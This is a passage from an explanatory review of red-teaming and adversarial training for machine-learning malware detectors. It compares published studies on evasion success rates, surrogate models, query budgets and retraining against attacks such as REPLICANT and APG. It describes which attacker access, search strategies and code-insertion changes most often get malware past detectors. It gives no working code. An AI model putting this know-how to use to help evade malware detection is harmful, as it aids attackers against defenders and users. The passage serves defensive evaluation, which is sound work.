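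Testers can't check thousands of variants by hand, but they can check a random sample and use the result to correct the success rate. In the earlier example, the detector originally caught 930 files but missed 186 of them after they were altered, a success rate of 20%. If the testers examined a random 50 of those 186 and found that 45 still did harm, they would estimate about 167 real evasions, or 18%.

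## How the tester's knowledge and number of tries change the result

Two testers can attack the same detector and check their variants equally carefully, yet report very different success rates because one has the whole model while the other sees only its verdicts, or because one gets a thousand tries at each file and the other gets twenty. Premise 2 of the argument for red-teaming is that testers have about the same knowledge and number of tries as real attackers, which nobody can judge from a success rate alone.

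### What the tester can see

In white-box testing, the tester has the whole model and can calculate how each feature affects the score. In grey-box testing, the tester can submit files and read their scores but can't look inside the model. In label-only black-box testing, the tester submits files and learns only whether the detector flags them.

Suppose a change lowers a file's score from 0.95 to 0.90 when the threshold is 0.87. A grey-box tester, who sees the score, can tell that the change helped and build on it, while a label-only tester gets the same verdict before and after and may well discard the change. Trend Micro's program found working evasions about eight times as often when it could read the score.

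Testers without access to the model can train a stand-in, called a surrogate, on similar files and attack it with full knowledge of how it works, hoping the same samples will also work against the target. Nasr and colleagues measured how much less often this succeeds against Magika, a Google model that identifies file types so that Gmail can send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner. With ten bytes changed per file, samples prepared on one surrogate succeeded against Magika 35% of the time, compared with 90% in the white-box setting. Preparing samples against several surrogates at once brought the rate close to that of a direct attack. At the time, outsiders didn't need a surrogate, because Google had published the version of Magika that Gmail was using.

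Papers name these access levels differently. Zhang and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who knows part of the system, such as how it extracts features, and can query the model. Their black-box attacker can only build a surrogate. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, call an attack black-box even though it uses the detector's score. McFadden and colleagues would call that attack grey-box. Two "black-box" success rates may therefore involve different kinds of access.

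Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target returns, how much data the attacker has, and how closely that data resembles the target's training data. Their example of the hardest case is a malware writer who can't query the victim's detector. They also found that some claims that a new attack beat an older one no longer held once the older attack had the same access.

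More information doesn't guarantee a better attack, though. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong image attack to use the top label's score, but an existing attack that used only the label mostly beat it.

### What the success rate counts

The attack success rate counts only malware that the detector caught before the attack, so it can differ from the total share that gets through. For example, a detector might miss 40 of 100 malicious files before anyone alters them. If the tester then alters the other 60 and 47 get through, the attack success rate is 47/60, or 78%, but the detector has missed 87% of all the files.

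The two figures can rank detectors differently. Suppose a second detector misses five of the same files at first, and 76 of the other 95 evade it after alteration. Its success rate is 80%, slightly worse than the first detector's, but it misses 81 files in all instead of 87. The success rate measures how well a detector withstands the attack, and the total measures how much malware gets through if an attacker alters every file the detector would have caught.

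Detectors are also hard to compare because each catches a different set of files. One that catches only blatant malware is tested only on attacks that modify blatant malware. To make the comparison fair, Li and colleagues attacked only the files that all nine of their models had caught. This left a small sample of 54 to 541 files, depending on the month and the false positive rate. The sample was also untypical, since it included only malware that even the weakest model could detect.

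Li and colleagues also show how much the result depends on the attack. A white-box attack in feature space got every file past their undefended Windows detector, while an attack that altered real programs and used the detector's score got 13% past it. White-box access isn't the only reason for the gap, since the second attack also had to keep the malware working. The second attack got more than 90% of files past MalConv, so it wasn't weak against every detector. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on both the model and the threat.

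### What a try costs

A query budget is the number of times the tester may submit a variant to the detector. Most researchers count every query equally. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) call that measure incomplete because a query the classifier flags may get the sender throttled or the account suspended. Their redesigned attacks cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though some needed far more queries in total.

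Stealthy attacks of this sort have drawn two criticisms. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), they can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and the unflagged queries also use resources. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert defenders.

Someone testing malware has less room to limit flagged queries. The attack succeeds as soon as the detector misses a working variant, so every failed try is a flagged one. Whether anyone notices depends on where the detector runs. *Breaking the Black Box* (2026) reports that most of the antivirus products in its tests set no strict query limits. An attacker with a private copy of such a product can fail repeatedly with little consequence, whereas failures against a company's monitored EDR system may alert an analyst.

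Even a few queries can reduce detection somewhat. In a test of 100 Android apps on VirusTotal's engines, *DroidBreaker* (2026) allowed ten queries and reduced the number of detections by 28.57% on average. That figure isn't an attack success rate, because an app flagged by 20 engines instead of 28 has still been caught. Each query also returned the number of engines that flagged the app, which gives a tester more information than a yes or no from a single product.

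### A label-only attack on seven Android detectors

McFadden and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind. Their method, REPLICANT, uses reinforcement learning to work out which changes to make and when to query. It trains by trial and error on a surrogate, gaining points when it gets malware past the model and losing points for every change and every failed submission. Each change adds code taken from harmless apps.

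The experiment combined seven types of detector, three feature sets and two training years to give 42 possible surrogates and 42 possible targets, or 1,764 pairings. The researchers split each year's training apps in half, so that a surrogate and a target from the same year learned from different apps. They then attacked each target with malware from the year after its training data, using up to twenty queries per sample. The target returned only its verdict.

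McFadden and colleagues gave earlier attacks the same access as the new one and, with one exception, the same set of changes, because a new method might otherwise succeed more often merely by having better code to add. The exception was AdvDroidZero, which performed poorly with the full set and kept a smaller one. The table gives the mean success rates. A matched surrogate has the same design, features and training year as the target. DRMD is a detector that McFadden and several of the same colleagues had designed.

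| Attack | All 1,764 pairings | Matched surrogate | DRMD, matched surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 78.8% | 96.6% | 90.2% |
| MEME, adapted from Windows | 73.2% | 89.8% | 83.1% |
| APG, the best earlier Android attack | 65.2% | 77.7% | 25.2% |
| AdvDroidZero | 61.5% | 61.5% | 14.5% |
| Random choice | 59.4% | 62.6% | 16.8% |
| EvadeDroid | 56.6% | 69.7% | 34.0% |

REPLICANT used an average of 7.4 queries per sample across all pairings, and 3.6 with a matched surrogate. If every failure used all twenty queries, successes across all pairings took about four queries on average.

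Random selection, using the same available changes and number of tries as REPLICANT but choosing the changes and when to query by chance, still got 59.4% of the malware through. REPLICANT got 78.8% through, so its learned strategy accounts for only about 19 percentage points. Most of the danger to these detectors comes from the available changes and the freedom to keep trying.

The older attacks were less effective without their usual access to the target. AdvDroidZero and EvadeDroid were designed to use the target's score, but here they could use only the surrogate's. EvadeDroid did slightly worse than chance across all pairings. APG, the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, still reached about 99% against Drebin's design and Sec-SVM with a matched surrogate, but it averaged 65.2% across all pairings.

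McFadden and colleagues calculated each variant's features from the known effects of the added code instead of building and running every app, so these rates, including the 78.8%, assume that the additions would work as expected. Other restricted feature-space attacks have the same limitation.

### Why a strategy transfers better than finished samples

McFadden and colleagues also used REPLICANT in the traditional way, letting it alter each sample until it fooled the surrogate and then submitting the result to the target. The table compares this with using the learned strategy directly on the target.

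| Difference between surrogate and target | Transferred strategy | Transferred samples |
|---|---|---|
| None (matched) | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Training year | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Type of detector | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Feature set | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| All three | 73.0% | 41.3% |
| Average of all pairings | 78.8% | 43.3% |

A finished sample has only as many changes as it took to fool the surrogate. If the target is a little harder to fool, or gives weight to other features, the sample fails and there is no second attempt. With a strategy, REPLICANT can add more code and submit again each time the target flags a variant, so it can work without the target's exact threshold. It relies only on a good estimate of which additions make malware look harmless, and the same additions seem to work against many detectors.

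A strategy learned on one feature set works less well against a target that uses a different one, because the target may not register some of the additions at all. The smallest of the three feature sets has 379 features and the largest has 11,912, so training on the smallest covers only a fraction of the changes that a detector with more features would register.

The comparison is uneven, however, because the strategy gets up to twenty queries and a finished sample gets one. REPLICANT took up to three queries on average to overtake the finished samples, so an attacker with a single try might do just as well with a sample prepared in advance. Random choice with twenty queries also beat the finished samples, by 59.4% to 43.3%, so the extra tries probably explain a good part of the strategy's lead. McFadden and colleagues emphasise that the skill of evasion transfers better than the samples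 it produces, which is fair for an attacker who can query the target. The malware writer in Suya and colleagues' hardest case can't, so 43.3% is the more relevant figure for that attacker.

### How labels and permitted changes affect the rate

In the main experiment, an app counted as malware if at least two of VirusTotal's engines flagged it. When McFadden and colleagues used a stricter definition that required four engines, REPLICANT's mean success rate at evasion rose from 78.8% to 94.1%.

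The stricter label removes doubtful cases, leaving malware that is easier to detect. Before any attack, detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 63.8% of the next year's malware under the looser label and 46.9% under the stricter one. The attack used only malware that every type of detector had caught. Under the looser label, few files qualified, and detectors recognised them with confidence. The stricter label let more files into the test, presumably including some that at least one detector had only just caught, and those take less effort to push below the detection threshold.

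McFadden and colleagues' second reason is that cleaner labels produce surrogates that resemble the targets more closely. That can't be the main explanation, because random choice doesn't use the surrogate's verdicts, yet its success rate rose even more, from 59.4% to 81.8%. Random choice under the stricter label therefore did better than REPLICANT under the looser one, so anyone who compared the two figures without knowing the labels would wrongly conclude that random choice was the stronger attack.

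The age of the malware matters too. REPLICANT's success rate was 70.0% on malware from the target's training year and 95.4% on malware from three years later, which the detectors were already bad at recognising.

The set of permitted changes can affect the ranking of attacks as well as their success rates. In a smaller experiment with Drebin's features, McFadden and colleagues tested AdvDroidZero and REPLICANT with 662 permitted changes and then with the full set of about 3,100. REPLICANT's success rate rose from 76.6% to 95.5%, while AdvDroidZero's fell from 51.8% to 34.7%, apparently because its search worked poorly with so many options. A low success rate with a long list of permitted changes may therefore mean only that the tester searched the list badly.

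### A weak tester makes a detector look safe

DRMD is the clearest case. A team that tested it with APG, AdvDroidZero, EvadeDroid and random choice would have found that no attack succeeded more than 34% of the time, and might reasonably have recommended it as the most robust of the seven. With the same access, REPLICANT got 90.2% of the malware past it, so the other four attacks had missed evasions that existed.

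An owner who wants to repair a detector should therefore give the tester as much access as possible. McFadden and colleagues use a white-box version of REPLICANT when they retrain detectors on successful attacks, because defenders have complete access to their own models. They add that a black-box test mixes up how robust the detector is with how hard it is to find an evasion without seeing inside. If a label-only tester fails, the owner can't tell which of the two was responsible.

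A white-box rate overstates what an outsider could do. The difference is small when the outsider has a good surrogate and several tries, and large when they have one surrogate and one try. Against the original detectors, across three years of later malware, white-box REPLICANT averaged 99.9% and the label-only version 93.9%. With Magika, the rate was 90% with white-box access and 35% with a single surrogate.

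### Do testers have the access that attackers have?

Whether a test gives the tester realistic access depends on the detector. If a vendor publishes its model, as Google did with Magika, outsiders have white-box access. If attackers can install the product and test variants privately, a label-only test with twenty tries is realistic and may even be too easy on the detector, since a real attacker can keep trying. If the detector runs only on the vendor's servers, or reports every alert to an analyst, the same test gives the attacker too much freedom.

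The surrogate is harder to judge. McFadden and colleagues trained surrogates and targets on separate apps, but both sets came from the same collection of Google Play apps and were labelled by the same rule. Suya and colleagues think that attackers usually have plenty of roughly similar data but can rarely draw on the same source as the target's training set, and they found little research on attackers in that position. Even the 73.0% figure, for pairings that differed in design, features and training year, comes from tests with a better-informed attacker than many vendors are likely to face. A vendor could check its exposure by having an outside team gather data and build a surrogate without help from the vendor's engineers.

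## Retraining a detector on the attacks that beat it

A tester with full access to a model can collect thousands of malware variants that the model gets wrong. Adversarial training adds them to the training data, labelled as malware. Premise 3 of the argument for red-teaming is that the retrained detector will catch those variants and others made the same way. Most published tests support this, but the gain depends heavily on which attack produced the variants. One standard Android detector was as easy to evade after fifteen rounds of retraining against a strong attack as it was before.

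### The formula

Ordinary training looks for the model settings that give the smallest average error on the training samples. Adversarial training looks for the settings that give the smallest average error after an attacker has altered each sample in the most damaging way allowed. McFadden and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over φ of the average, over all (x, y) in D, of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(clf_φ(x′), y) ]

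- **D** is the training data, **x** is one program's feature list, and **y** is its correct label.
- **φ** stands for all the numbers that training can adjust, such as Drebin's weights, and **clf_φ** is the detector with those numbers.
- **Δ(x)** is the set of feature lists that an attacker can reach from x with the permitted changes, and **x′** is one of them.
- **L** is the loss, which is small when the detector is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong.

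A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a detector gives a malicious app a 95% probability of being malware, the loss is 0.05. If it gives an altered version only 20%, the loss is 1.6. The inner "max" picks the altered version with the highest loss, and the outer "min" adjusts φ until even that version has a low loss.

A detector trained only on altered programs may get worse at ordinary ones, so many researchers mix the two. For each sample they minimise

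λ × (loss on the worst altered version) + (1 − λ) × (loss on the unaltered program)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.5.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for real software. McFadden and colleagues' Android experiments allow about 3,100 changes, and there are more than 10^28 ways to choose just ten of them. In practice, retraining uses an attack instead of the exact maximum, so the detector learns only from the variants that attack finds.

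### The loop

The owner attacks the current detector, collects the variants that evade it, and labels them as malware. The owner then retrains the detector on these variants together with the original data, and attacks the new detector. One round is rarely enough, because the retrained detector has different weaknesses.

The invented detector from earlier flags any app that scores 1 or more. Permission to send texts weighs +2 and the call that reads the phone's identity number weighs +1.5, so the malicious app scores 3.5. In this example, the tester may add four harmless components (a settings screen, a calendar view, a weather panel and a map), each weighing −1.5.

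In the first round, the tester lowers the score to 0.5 by adding the settings screen and the calendar. The owner labels this variant as malware and retrains. Because some malware in the training data now has both components, they are weaker evidence that an app is harmless, and their weights shrink to −0.5 each. The old variant now scores 2.5. In the second round, the tester adds the weather panel and the map, which still weigh −1.5 each, and evades the detector again. The owner retrains again, and those two weights also shrink to −0.5 each.

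| Version of the malicious app | Original detector | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Settings screen and calendar | 0.5 (missed) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Weather panel and map | 0.5 (missed) | 0.5 (missed) | 2.5 |
| All four components | −2.5 (missed) | −0.5 (missed) | 1.5 |

A third attack fails even with all four components. An owner who stopped after one round and retested only the old variant would have believed the detector was repaired. The repair also raised the score of a harmless messaging app with the text permission and a settings screen from 0.5 to 1.5, so the detector now flags it.

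A few wrong labels can undo the benefit of retraining. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, mislabelled variants that made up 0.5% of the training data raised the evasion rate against the retrained classifier from 26.1% to 92.8%.

Testing a retrained detector also requires a newly trained attacker. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, warn that new variants from an old attacker resemble those in the training data, so catching them is weak evidence of robustness. They train a new attacker from scratch against the finished model and report its success rate. Results from McFadden and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. A white-box attacker with a fixed strategy got 0.1% of malware past their hardened detectors, while in a separate test an attacker with free access to the detectors got 9.9% past.

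It is hard to tell when to stop retraining, because new variants may become rarer only because the attacker needs more training. In a smaller trial, McFadden and colleagues gave the attacker the same amount of training in every round, and the number of new variants fell from 15,776 in the first round to 82 in the fifteenth. An owner could easily take this as a sign that few gaps remained. When the researchers doubled the attacker's training every five rounds, round 11 produced 3,444 new variants, compared with 88 under the fixed schedule. Most of the apparent improvement by that round was therefore due to the attacker having too little training.

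### Why random changes are not enough

Image researchers often train a model on randomly cropped or rotated copies of each picture, a technique called data augmentation. The malware equivalent is to train on files altered at random in ways that keep them working. Adversarial training uses the same kinds of changes but picks the ones that fool the current model.

*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on MalConv, the neural network that reads a Windows file's raw bytes. It used three white-box attacks. Displacement moves blocks of code to another part of the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing. In-place replacement rewrites instructions as equivalent ones. The third attack appends bytes to the end of the file. Each attack ran for up to 200 passes on each of 100 malicious files, and MalConv's detection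 threshold allowed false alarms on 0.1% of harmless files. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Attack | Original MalConv | After training on random changes of the same kind | Best result of adversarial training on that attack alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | 90% | 78% | 5% |
| Appended bytes | 84% | 79% | 30% |
| In-place replacement | 26% | 26% | 6% |

The last column gives the best result from several set-ups that trained only on that attack, so it slightly overstates how well such training works. When Lucas and colleagues matched the training settings, training on guided displacement still cut the success rate to 13%, compared with 78% for random displacement. The comparison for in-place replacement is less even, because the model trained on random changes got less than half of the full training run.

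The loss explains most of the difference. If the detector still rates a malicious file 90% likely to be malware after a random change, the loss is about 0.1 and training hardly adjusts the model. A guided change that lowers the rating to 20% produces a loss fifteen times as large. Guided variants also didn't take much longer to make. Guided displacement and appended bytes took at most 12–20% longer than their random versions, and guided in-place replacement was nearly four times faster than random replacement.

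### How strong the training attack has to be

Earlier researchers had not retrained raw-byte detectors on such attacks because it took too much computing time. In-place replacement originally took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. Lucas and colleagues calculate that one run through their training data at that speed, one file at a time, would have taken about 31 years. They made the attack code faster, spread the work over more than 140 parallel workers on thirteen servers, and stopped each attack early. A run then took one to ten days.

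Stopping early had little downside. The table shows displacement. One pass means the attack has gone through the whole file once.

| Passes per training file | Average time per file | Success of the full attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None (original detector) | – | 90% |
| 1 | 28 seconds | 30% |
| 3 | 45 seconds | 16% |
| 5 | 63 seconds | 13% |
| 10 | 101 seconds | 9% |

A single pass produced about three-quarters of the improvement, even though the attacker in the final test could make up to 200. Similarly, training on displaced files that had grown by at most 1% protected the detector against growth of 5% about as well as training on the larger changes did. Lucas and colleagues conclude that training on the right kind of attack matters more than training on its most powerful version. This helps defenders with limited budgets, though the evidence comes from three attacks and two neural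 networks of a similar type.

Training on stronger attacks can make a detector worse. When Lucas and colleagues added files with up to 5% appended bytes to the training data, the success rate of that attack rose from 84% to 94%. The retrained model was worse at separating ordinary malware from harmless files. Keeping false alarms at 0.1% required such a strict threshold that the model caught only 17% of unaltered malware, down from 96%, so most malware could evade it without being modified.

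An owner who expects several kinds of attack can train a detector on all of them at once. After this training, displacement attacks succeeded 14% of the time, in-place replacement 13% and appended bytes 21%. Models trained specifically against displacement or in-place replacement resisted those attacks better, but mixed training worked better than specialised training against appended bytes. The researchers suggest combining several specialised models but did not test this.

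### Why the choice of training attacker matters

McFadden and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, with seven Android detectors that use Drebin's features. They hardened one copy of each detector against REPLICANT and another against APG, which always adds whatever lowers the score most. Both attackers had white-box access and could make the same changes. After fifteen rounds, they tested each copy against both attackers, using malware from the two years after its training data. The first two columns of figures are for the copies trained on REPLICANT.

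| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on APG, attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin's linear model | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Sec-SVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
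| RAMDA (neural network) | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC (neural network) | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| **Mean** | **9.9%** | **16.3%** | **62.4%** | **35.6%** |

Training on REPLICANT's attacks protected most detectors against both REPLICANT and APG. Training on APG's attacks gave the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD moderate protection against APG but left them highly vulnerable to REPLICANT.

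McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. APG is greedy and deterministic, so it makes the same few changes every time it attacks a given model, and a detector can learn to resist those changes without learning much about the thousands of others. REPLICANT experiments while it learns, and the researchers keep every evasion it finds, including clumsy early ones. The detector therefore trains on many different variants of each app. This explanation seems right, since the repair in the invented example also held only once the training data covered all four components. However, an attacker that tries more routes also tends to produce more variants, so quantity may explain part of the gain.

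Variety can't explain every result in the table. Drebin's linear model trained on APG's variants for fifteen rounds, and APG still got every sample past it. Premise 3 fails in that case, since the detector had trained on the same kind of attack. One plausible reason is that a linear model has a single weight per feature. Retraining can shrink the weights that APG exploited last time, but APG then exploits the next most useful ones, as the tester did in round 2 of the example. With about 3,100 changes available, fifteen rounds may not exhaust them.

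HCC, which learns to group similar apps together before it classifies them, is the other exception. After training on REPLICANT, it missed only 18.2% of REPLICANT's variants, but APG got past it 51.2% of the time. After training on APG instead, that figure was 46.6%, and the margins of error overlap. HCC evidently has a weakness to APG that neither kind of training removes, and McFadden and colleagues don't explain it. Without HCC, the mean success rate for APG against the detectors trained on REPLICANT would be 10.5% instead of 16.3%, so the mean makes HCC look more robust than it is and the other detectors look weaker.

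### Whether the training variants must be possible programs

Real malware has to work, but the samples used to retrain a detector don't. Owners could save a great deal of computing if retraining on feature lists that no working program could have improved the detector as much as retraining on working malware.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested this on a machine-learning component of a well-known commercial antivirus product, supplied by an industrial partner. The component reads a sandbox report listing the files a program touched, the registry entries (Windows settings) it changed, the commands it ran and the system functions it looked up. The researchers hardened one copy with a gradient-based method, which uses the model's own equations to calculate how to shift its input numbers, whether or not any program could produce the result. They hardened another with AutoRobust, which learns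 by trial and error like REPLICANT and makes only feasible changes. AutoRobust could add entries to any part of the report and replace most kinds of entry, but it couldn't remove entries or replace system functions, because either change might break the malware.

After fifteen rounds, a newly trained attacker tried to evade each copy.

| Training | Success with up to 1,000 changes | Success with up to 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
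|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Gradient-based training made almost no difference. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues reason that it strengthens the model only against inputs that no attacker can produce.

Lucas and colleagues got a milder result with a similar shortcut. They overwrote the most influential bytes of each training file without ensuring that the file still ran. Training on these broken files cut the success rate of displacement attacks from 90% to 67% and that of appended-byte attacks from 84% to 54%. So impossible samples can help, but feasible ones helped more in both studies. Training on the broken files also reduced the share of ordinary malware that MalConv caught from 96% to 86%.

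The AutoRobust figures are the best in this literature, but several features of the test made them easier to achieve. All the malware came from three families, chosen because their malicious behavior doesn't require an internet connection. An evasion counted only if the model rated the report at least as likely to be harmless as malicious, but a product with a strict limit on false alarms may need a different threshold. The method also edited reports rather than programs. Rebuilding and running the malware after every change would have taken about seven years per training session on the researchers' equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. The researchers manually checked on a few running programs that such changes were possible and left the malware working.

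Their paper also offers a guarantee. Suppose an attacker scores 1 for each evasion and 0 for each failure. If the best possible attacker with a given capability set averages 1 − p, the model resists that capability set with probability p. This is true, but it is close to a definition, and it applies only to the best possible attacker. A real attacker that fails every time shows only that it found no evasion. In round 11 of the Android trial, 3,444 variants turned up after the attacker got more training, so a rate of 0.0% is better read as a strong result against one attacker than as proof that no evasion exists.

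### How far the gaps close

On this evidence, premise 3 is mostly right about detectors that train on guided, varied and feasible attacks over many rounds, though "closes" is too strong for most of them. A white-box attacker still gets about one sample in ten past the Android detectors that trained on REPLICANT, and a criminal may need only one to get through. The rate is closer to one in three for a raw-byte detector facing appended bytes. CrowdStrike's own figures also show a large but partial gain.

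Even this view is tentative. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* that the effect on real-world detection remains poorly understood, because earlier researchers often varied one factor at a time or relied on weak tests. The later REPLICANT experiment addresses part of this problem by using stronger attackers and a wider range of detectors, but it covers only Android, one feature set and one collection of changes.

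### Malice or the marks of the tool

A retrained detector may have learned to recognise the attack tool. Automated changes can leave traces, such as an odd combination of added parts. If every sample with those traces is labelled malware, the detector can do very well on the tool's next batch of variants without getting any better at recognising harmful behaviour.

The good results against a second attacker don't rule this out, because REPLICANT and APG drew on the same collection of code fragments from harmless apps. A single fragment is poor evidence of malware, since it also occurs in a harmless app, but an app that contains fragments from a dozen unrelated apps is unusual. A detector that had learned to spot such mixtures would resist both attackers. It might do much worse against an attacker that makes different changes, which premise 4 covers.

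Lucas and colleagues worried about a related shortcut. A detector trained on many variants of a few malicious files can memorise the bytes that the attack never changes and use them to recognise the files. They therefore used 126,009 files across their training and test sets, compared with 200 in earlier research on the same attacks. Nearly a third of the training files available for alteration were harmless, and these kept the label "harmless" after the attack changed them. This is also a sensible precaution against the detector learning the marks that the attack tool leaves, because those marks then appear under both labels.

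Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used a program that finds the smallest part of a report that still leads to the same verdict to see what their model relied on. Before hardening, the model relied heavily on file names, which malware can change at will. During retraining, file names became less important and system functions, which the attacker could add to but not replace, became more important, as one would hope. But executed commands also became more important, and the attacker could replace those. With only three families of malware, the model might also have memorised a few fixed traits of each, much as Lucas and colleagues feared.

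Learning to recognize the attack tool's traces can still help, because criminals may use the same tool, and the detector would catch them much as a traditional signature does. It becomes a problem when the owner mistakes it for general resistance to attacks, or when honest developers' programs contain similar traces. An owner can test for it by running the attack tool on a large set of harmless programs and scanning the results. If the hardened detector flags many more of the modified programs than of the originals, it has learned to detect the tool.

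## Whether hardening holds against untested attacks and later malware

An owner who retrains a detector on variants made by one tool mostly wants it to catch future malware that criminals alter with other tools. Premise 4 of the argument for red-teaming is that retraining improves detection of that malware too.

A later attack can be new in three ways. The attacker may choose and combine familiar changes differently (a new strategy), make changes that the training never included, or start from malware unlike anything in the training data (concept drift). The invented Android detector resists the first kind but can still miss the other two. After two rounds of retraining, it flagged the malicious app even with all four harmless components added, so no new combination of those four would evade it. But if the tester finds a fifth component, say a photo gallery that still weighs −1.5, the app's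 score falls from 1.5 to 0 and the detector misses it. An app that steals passwords through a fake login page may need neither the text permission nor the identity call, and would then score 0 with no harmless components added.

### What a clean test can show

Suppose testers attack a hardened detector with 300 fresh variants and none gets past. The true evasion rate could still be above zero. If each variant has a probability p of getting through, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n variants and no evasions, the rule is:

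upper bound ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the testers would need 3,000 variants with no evasions.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that a trial didn't find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples of more than 30, and advises asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for side effects. The equivalent question for a malware test is how strong the attacker was, because a weak attacker can fail 300 times against a detector that a stronger one would beat.

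The calculation also assumes that the variants succeed or fail independently. If the testers made ten variants from each of 30 malicious files, the ten from a given file may well all succeed or all fail. The effective sample size is then closer to 30 than to 300, and the bound is closer to 10%.

A bigger limitation is that the 1% applies only to variants made by the same attack tool, with the same permitted changes, from the same collection of malware. The test puts no bound on a criminal's success rate with a different tool, and running the same tool another 10,000 times wouldn't provide one.

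Even against the attacks tested, a 1% evasion rate may not be low enough. A criminal who can submit 100 variants, each with an independent 1% chance of evading the detector, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

### A new strategy with familiar changes

In the experiment by McFadden and colleagues, hardening against REPLICANT, the stronger attack, also protected most detectors against APG, but hardening against APG left most of them exposed to REPLICANT. A detector's owner can't know in advance that the next criminal's attack will be weaker than the red team's.

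The PAD-SMA defence withstood the attacks in earlier tests but not a stronger one introduced later. It pairs an Android malware detector with a second model that looks for signs of tampering, both trained on a mixture of attacks. In the earlier tests, none of fifteen gradient-based attacks got more than 16.55% of the malware past it, even with no limit on the number of changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) reports that a new attack designed for yes/no features like Drebin's got 94.56% past the same defence.

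They attacked eight models in all. The table shows the undefended neural network and the three models that used adversarial training.

| Model | Up to 10 features changed | Up to 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained on one type of attack (AT-rFGSM) | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% |
| Trained on a mixture, with a second model (PAD-SMA) | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% |

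The other four defences added a second model without adversarial training, and the attack beat each of them more than 90% of the time with at most ten changes. Adversarial training did force the attacker to change more features, with a typical successful attack changing 30 against AT-MaxMA, compared with four against the undefended network. That helps if the attacker can make only a few changes, but it is much less protection than the earlier tests of PAD-SMA suggested.

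The new method accounts for only part of the difference. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi criticise earlier testers for running their attacks for too few steps and with the same settings against every defence. When they gave older attacks up to 10,000 steps and tuned them to each model, three versions of a standard gradient-based attack got between 69% and 80% of the malware past PAD-SMA. Much of PAD-SMA's apparent robustness had probably come from weak testing, though differences in data between the two evaluations may also have contributed.

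The attacker's knowledge mattered even more than the method. When the new attack was aimed only at the malware detector and not at PAD-SMA's second model, it succeeded 3.32% of the time. A red team that didn't know about the second model could have reported that the defence was almost unbeatable.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested feature-space attacks and didn't build the altered apps, so 94.56% doesn't measure the share of working malware that would escape detection. It is still a fair challenge to the earlier result, which also came from changing feature values.

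### Changes that the training left out

To test hardening directly against new changes, McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android detectors using only half of their roughly 3,100 available changes. They then attacked the detectors six times, starting with the same half and adding a tenth of the full set each time, so that the last attack could use every change.

With only the changes used in training, white-box REPLICANT got 8.7% of the malware past detectors hardened on its own attacks and 49.5% past detectors hardened on APG's. With the full set of changes, those rates rose to 91.3% and 96.1%. Training on REPLICANT's more varied attacks worked better at every stage, but its advantage shrank from about 41 percentage points to about five with the full set.

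The collapse is striking because the extra changes, like those used in training, were code fragments from harmless apps. Detectors that had trained on the full set for fifteen rounds missed only 9.9% of REPLICANT's variants. The owner's list of changes therefore needs to include the ones that criminals use, but any harmless app is a possible source of new fragments.

The experiment also suggests that the hardened detectors were not merely recognising the marks of the attack tool. If they had learned to spot apps assembled from unrelated parts, they should also have caught many of the apps assembled from new parts. More likely, they had learned to give less weight to particular harmless features, and the new parts contained others that they still treated as signs of a safe app.

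A white-box attacker is close to the worst case, so an attacker without inside knowledge of the detector might succeed less than 91.3% of the time. But one with a better set of changes could succeed more often, and McFadden and colleagues call it an open question which set is strongest.

### Two attacks on one Windows detector

Li and colleagues at Purdue University compared two attacks that have much less in common. They attacked AdvDA, a detector designed to keep up with concept drift. It turns each Windows file into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Each month it retrains on malware from March to May 2024, plus 500 labelled files from the current month, learning features that look alike in the old and new files.

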